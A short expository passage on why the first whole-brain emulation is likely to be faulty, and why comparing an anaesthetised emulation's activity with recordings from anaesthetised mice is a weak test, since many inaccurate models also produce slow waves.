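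The first whole-brain emulation will probably be faulty even if its parts are good. The simulated patch of rat cortex passed several tests but still became unstable at some settings when its modellers connected it to its neighbours. Researchers could limit the harm by keeping the first runs very short and simulating an anaesthetic. They could then compare the emulation's activity with recordings from anaesthetised mice. But anaesthetised cortex often produces slow waves, which many inaccurate models can also produce, so an emulation could pass this test and still malfunction when the researchers wake it.
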